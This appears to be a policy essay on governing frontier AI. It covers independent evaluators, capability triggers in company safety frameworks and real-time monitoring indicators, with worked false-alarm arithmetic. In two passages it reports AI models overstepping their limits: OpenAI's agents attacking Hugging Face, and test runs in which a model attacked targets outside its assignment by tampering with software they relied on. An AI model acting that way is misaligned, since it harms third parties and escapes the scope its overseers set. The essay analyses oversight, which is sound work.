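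Embedded evaluators may improve a company's own decisions but tell the public little if the company can remove their evidence or end their access after an unwelcome finding. METR has helped to write a standard on the independence, access and transparency of outside evaluations, which could be a starting point for setting the evaluators' terms. Evaluators would also need a protected right to publish their main conclusions, even if the company could keep technical details secret.

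Government institutes can also suffer from leadership turnover. Chris Fall resigned as head of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models, after only three months, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. Companies are less likely to share sensitive data with an institute if they don't know who will be running it next year.

### Triggers that create duties

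A trigger is an indicator value, fixed in advance, at which someone must take a stated action. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as giving serious help to people trying to make biological weapons. If a model reached a threshold, Anthropic had to apply stronger safeguards or, if it could not, pause development.

The version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework published in April 2025 has two main capability levels. A model that reaches "High" in an area such as cyber security needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development, because it could do serious harm even if OpenAI never released it. In cyber security, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

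GPT-6 Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated Critical in cyber security. The company had first treated a model as High in February 2026. On 7 August it said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached Critical, and paused internal work on the model that didn't meet stricter controls, Reuters reported. It confirmed the rating on 1 September in *Path to Astra*. Two days later it began giving selected customers a version that refuses advanced cyber requests. Only a small group of testers could use the full cyber abilities, according to Axios.

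The rating therefore changed how OpenAI handled the model and who could use it, but did not stop the release, which the framework allows if the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI also paused some training in August, but this followed its agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face, so the framework was not the only reason for that month's precautions.

AISI tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked targets outside its assignment by tampering with software they relied on, compared with 6.3% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The Next Web reported these results on 28 September, more than three weeks after customers began to receive Astra. The results show how much depended on OpenAI's safeguards, but not that those safeguards were inadequate. If AISI had published them before the release, outsiders could have questioned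 OpenAI's decision to release Astra while the company could still change it.

OpenAI acted in August without proof that Astra had the dangerous ability, because it couldn't rule it out. Several companies had done the same in 2025, when they added safeguards to models that might have helped novices make biological weapons. Acting without proof causes more false alarms but makes it less likely that a danger is missed, which is sensible when the response is a restriction the company can later lift.

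The most serious criticism is that companies can rewrite their triggers. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy relies more on published risk reports, and METR has found fault with two of them. In August, Axios reported that OpenAI planned to rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack.

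A company has good reason to revise a trigger if the threshold is too vague to test or doesn't cover a danger that researchers have since discovered. Anthropic can also argue that pausing alone would only let a less careful company take the lead. But a promise to stop is least reliable if the company can withdraw it just when stopping becomes expensive. Companies could make revisions easier to judge by applying the old and new rules to the same model for a year and publishing both results. Readers would then see whether the new rule had allowed a model that the old one would have stopped.

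In the summer of 2026, two members of the US House of Representatives introduced the Frontier Act, which would let the government, instead of the companies, decide whether to suspend the development or release of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Officials would still need evidence of that risk, and the company developing the model would hold much of it.

### Faster reports and more indicators

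In a study for RAND, Sarma and colleagues argue that yearly assessments will be too slow if AI with very large effects arrives in the late 2020s. They want monitors to follow several indicators in real time, including task-length horizons, scores on private benchmarks and researchers' accounts of how much AI helps them. They compare this to quantitative finance, where analysts combine many imperfect signals and keep updating their estimates. Under their proposal, companies would record internal data in standard formats so that they could later share summaries with regulators without revealing their methods.

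Secrecy is probably a bigger obstacle than money. In late 2025 METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three main lines of work for 2026, which is less than the estimated computing cost of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof. Companies keep their data secret, and standard formats wouldn't give any of them a reason to share first.

Frequent checks also produce more false alarms. Suppose an indicator has a 5% chance of giving a false alarm each time someone checks it. With one check a year, there will be a false alarm in 5% of years. With monthly checks, there will be at least one in 46% of years if the errors are independent. With monthly checks of five independent indicators, this rises to 95%. If officials check a single indicator monthly and respond only when it gives an alarm two months in a row, they will respond to a false alarm in less than 3% of years, but they will also respond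 to real breakthroughs a month later.

Waiting for a second reading of an indicator helps only with errors that change from month to month. If companies trained their models on a benchmark, its scores may be too high every time, so monitors also need indicators that can go wrong for different reasons, such as a private test, a record of real work and a measure of spending.

Sarma and colleagues suggest two triggers for reconsidering plans that assume advanced AI is still far away: AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own, and AI automating more than half of AI research. Both have the same problem as the vague forecasts in older surveys. Without precise resolution criteria, people could argue for years about whether either had been met. Whether AI already meets the first depends on how easy the project's results are to check. Anthropic's figure for the share of research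 that Claude leads isn't enough to show whether the second has been met, because leading research under supervision isn't the same as automating it.

They are cautious about automatic "trip wires". AI has passed professional exams and saturated benchmarks that were supposed to last for years, but none of these events alone caused a dramatic change in policy. They therefore see indicators mainly as a way to organise regular reassessment. I think the best compromise is to make the review automatic and leave the response open. An alarm that is right 17% of the time, like the one in the earlier example, easily justifies a meeting and more tests, but not a year-long ban.

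The right trigger also depends on how long the response takes to prepare. Sarma and colleagues would base security measures on a model's capabilities before release, and support for workers on observed changes in jobs and wages. But retraining programmes and better unemployment insurance take years to set up, so a government that waits for job losses before starting on them will be too late, even if its indicator works perfectly.
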